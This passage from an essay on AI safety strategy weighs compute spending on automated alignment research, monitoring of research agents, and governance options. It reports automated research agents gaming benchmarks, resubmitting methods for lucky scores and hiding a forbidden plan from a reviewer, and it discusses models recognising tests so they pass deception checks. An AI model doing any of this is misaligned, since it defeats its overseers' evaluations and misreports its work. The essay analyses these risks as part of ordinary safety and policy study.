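Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. They warn that their results may not carry over to research that people find hard to supervise. Examples include getting a model to report what it knows when nobody else knows the answer, and scalable oversight, or supervising an AI whose work is too difficult for people to judge.

Suppose an automated researcher reports that it has removed a model's hidden aims, and the model now passes every test for deception. The method may have worked, or the model may have learned to recognise the tests, and the score would be the same either way. Extra compute lets the researcher try more methods, but that also makes it more likely that one of them will produce a model that passes the tests for the wrong reason.

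Luck can also make a method look better than it is. If a test of 150 equally good methods has a typical random error of two points per score, the top scorer will look about five points better than it is. Chen and colleagues were able to check for this with a benchmark on which the agents had not been trying to improve their scores, but nobody has a trustworthy benchmark of that kind for hidden aims.

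The agent doing the research might also be dishonest. Of the 1,601 attempts in the study, 39 involved cheating. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, it either built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to hide a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one could tamper with the scoring.

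Flaws could accumulate if each generation of AI aligns the next. If each generation had a 2% chance of introducing a serious flaw that nobody noticed, the chance of at least one such flaw after ten generations would be about 18%. The Decoder quotes Anthropic as saying that whether alignment can be solved under full recursive self-improvement is "something we are least certain about", because rare cases of misalignment could compound until people lose control.

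Even honest alignment research may progress more slowly than capability research. Some failures may appear only when agents work for days, and researchers may need many such runs to see them. Capability research usually gets quicker feedback, for example from whether a program runs. AI assistance could therefore speed up both kinds of research and still leave alignment further behind. But a large supply of compute would help most with long experiments, so they support the frontier strategy better than the successes that needed little compute.

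Some hard safety problems might be stated so that their solutions can be checked. Finke suggests that a council of experts could publish a list of specific problems whose solutions would provide a foundation for safe AI, like the prize problems in mathematics. One problem might be to prove that a system meets a stated safety requirement. Automated researchers could search for a formal proof, which a computer can check quickly. But people would still have to decide whether the requirement captured what they meant by safety.

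### Defence and longer testing

Success is easier to measure in defence, because a software flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't. AISI found that the best downloadable models were roughly four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. The owners of the closed models therefore have about that long to find flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too. This head start is one of the best reasons to want careful developers at the frontier.

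But after a model finds a software flaw, the software's owner has to repair it and every user has to install the repair, which may take longer than the lead lasts. Compute helps even less against biological weapons, because an AI that designs a vaccine can't manufacture it and deliver it to everyone. Attackers could also steal a model that finds software flaws and use it themselves. Anthropic's recent security fixes may have made such a theft harder, but that depends on how serious the problems were.

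Longer testing can use a lot of compute, because testers need many trials to find a rare failure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in *N* attempts, they need about 3*N* attempts. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by the company's research and engineering agents in August 2026. Testers would need about 141,000 trials to have the same chance of seeing a failure that rare. Those trials would take a manageable amount of compute if each were a single decision, but a very large amount if each were a task lasting days.

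Failures this rare still matter because Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions that month, and the system blocked over 21,000 of them. People also struggle to keep up. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. With more compute, it could flag more transcripts, but a person would still have to judge the difficult ones.

Testing is also less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In their experiments on larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that made a model more aware that it was in a test. If a model behaves well only in tests, running 141,000 trials on it will not show how it behaves elsewhere.

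### What developers have spent

In September 2026, Anthropic published figures on its own compute use. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers disclose how much of their research AI performs, how well they oversee their agents, and how they divide their compute. In the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. The share was about 12% for the part of that research that AI carried out.

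These figures leave out the compute Anthropic uses to serve customers, and they cover a single week, two months before Amodei called for a slower pace. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic calls them conservative estimates and warns that compute is an imperfect measure, since some safety research takes a lot of people's time but little computing. Anthropic has since moved staff to safety and security, which may have increased its safety effort more than a few extra percentage points of compute would.

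Still, 6% of research compute isn't much for Anthropic, whose strategy depends on the value of doing safety work at the frontier. The company expects its figures to change if developers coordinate on a slower pace, which suggests that competition keeps the share down. It also wants other developers to publish comparable figures. Until they do, nobody can tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

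In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never got close to the promised 20%.

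The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it was for a fifth of the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company's compute quadrupled every year, that amount would be 5% of the total after one year and just over 1% after two. A more useful promise would commit a share of current research compute to safety, define what counts as safety, and let an outsider check the records. Anthropic has published a share but hasn't promised to maintain it.

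### What spending more would cost

If each doubling of compute yields 3.25 months of progress, a leader that is *L* months ahead could move an estimated fraction 1 − 2^(−*L*/3.25) of its capability research compute to safety before a rival caught up. The last column of the table assumes that the leader starts with Anthropic's 6% share for safety and uses the other 94% for capability.

| Lead | Capability compute it could move | Resulting share for safety |
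|---|---|---|
| One month | 19% | 24% |
| Three months | 47% | 50% |
| Seven months | 78% | 79% |
| Nine months | 85% | 86% |

A company one month ahead of a domestic rival could move only about 19% of its compute to safety before losing its lead, while a country seven months ahead could move about 78%. Raising the share for safety from 6% to the 20% that OpenAI promised would delay a company by about three weeks, half as long as Anthropic's six-week delay. Competition is therefore a weak excuse for staying at 6%, at least if the extra compute can be put to good use on safety.

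The estimates assume that a leader moves its compute once and that everyone's compute then grows at the usual rate. They assume that rivals don't change pace in response, that the safety work adds nothing to capability, and that the leader keeps none of its lead in reserve. They also depend on how many months of lead a doubling of compute is worth, which is uncertain. If it is worth 4.5 months, as some of IFP's other figures imply, the company could move only 14% of its compute and the country 66%.

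At either rate, a domestic law or pact that made every American company move the same share of its compute to safety research would have a much larger effect than one company doing so alone. It would need auditors who could tell safety research from capability research labeled as safety.

But a country that moved 78% of its capability compute to safety work would also have slowed down by seven months. Statement 4 in the original argument is that careful developers should stay at the frontier and direct much of their compute to safety. Above a modest share, doing so is therefore itself a way to slow down within a lead, and it has the same limits.

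IFP proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to create severe risks. If developers passed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move compute and talent to making further automation safer, strengthening society's defences, or running existing models for more people. Companies would probably prefer running existing models, because customers pay for it. That would slow capability research but wouldn't do much to solve alignment, so a government that wanted more safety research would have to ask for it specifically.

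### Research that speeds up everything

Some safety work also makes models more capable, so moving compute to it delays a company's capability progress less. Suppose a company moves half its capability compute to safety, and a third of the moved compute still improves capability. The delay is about 1.9 months, compared with 3.25 months if none of it did. The shorter delay is better for the company, but it also means the frontier slows less. A company under pressure will tend to choose the safety projects that help its products most, and may neglect those that society needs most.

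Automated alignment research clearly carries this risk. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study read papers, proposed methods, trained models and tried to raise scores on safety benchmarks. Replacing those benchmarks with tests of coding ability would turn the same system into one that automates capability research.

In November 2026, METR published the best outside evidence of how much AI is speeding up research at a frontier company. It had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that the models' benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's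 *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, which mostly assisted human researchers instead of working alone.

METR thought the true acceleration on well-specified tasks could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it might overstate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR gave little weight to employees' own estimates that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

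Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The concern is reasonable, but withholding the causes also protects the company's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged. The public has reason to want independent evidence. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

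If capability research has doubled in speed and safety research hasn't sped up, half as much new safety work gets done between one capability advance and the next. METR studied capabilities, so its report doesn't show whether safety research has accelerated as much. The higher share of safety work in Anthropic's AI-driven research is mildly encouraging. But even if AI doubled the speed of both kinds of research, legislators, auditors and foreign negotiators would have half as long to respond to each advance.

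When progress is faster, a doubling of compute equals fewer months of progress, so a company could also give safety work more compute for the same delay. But its lead might also shrink, because a rival that stayed at full speed would gain more ground each month.

There may not be much time for the strategy to work. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also notes that METR's own team had not expected a large acceleration. If that timing is right, automated researchers would have about a year to move from failures that have benchmarks to problems that nobody can yet check.

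### Who should hold the compute

Private companies now own most of the relevant compute and decide how to use it. They also have the models, the staff and the ability to act quickly. But Karpf argues that technology follows money unless regulation changes the incentives, and calls a race for customers and investors between a few unrestrained companies "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". The fate of OpenAI's superalignment team supports his argument. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so outside shareholders may ask why it is moving chips away from profitable work. A legal minimum for safety would make that decision easier to explain, because competitors would have to do the same.

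A national project could avoid some of the waste of competition. Suppose four equal companies pooled their compute. The project could give three quarters of it to safety and still use as much for capability as any one of the companies had before. If each company had been using 6% of its compute for safety, the project would use about 12 times as much for safety as the four had together. Real companies aren't equal and don't combine so neatly, but much of what they spend racing one another adds nothing to the country's lead.

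Governments might not use a national project this way. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. A project with that aim would have as much reason to neglect safety as a company does, and fewer outsiders could see what it was doing. It might also persuade China to pool its companies' compute, which could erase most of the American lead. Whoever ran the project would also control the most powerful AI in the country.

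A joint international project would remove the main reason for countries to race. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organisation allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would have no foreign rival to overtake, so it could spend nearly all of its compute on safety for as long as necessary. But stopping everyone else from developing advanced AI would require much the same enforcement as MIRI's treaty. Each member would also learn the others' methods, so if the project collapsed, they would all restart closer to the frontier. The country hosting the chips could also seize them.

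Countries could instead share safety research and keep capability development separate or paused. A joint institute could study existing models, run long tests, and try to develop reliable scores for problems whose solutions nobody can yet check. This would be easier to agree on than jointly building the next model, and much of the work wouldn't require members to reveal their best training methods. In Gan's model of a pause, verified safety research in both countries also helps the agreement last longer.

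Who should own the compute may also depend on its use. Universities can already afford the sort of automated research that Chen and colleagues did. Defence needs the newest models and the cooperation of whoever runs the vulnerable systems, so companies and national governments are well placed to do it. Companies can run the long tests before a release, but someone who doesn't profit from the release should decide whether the model has passed.
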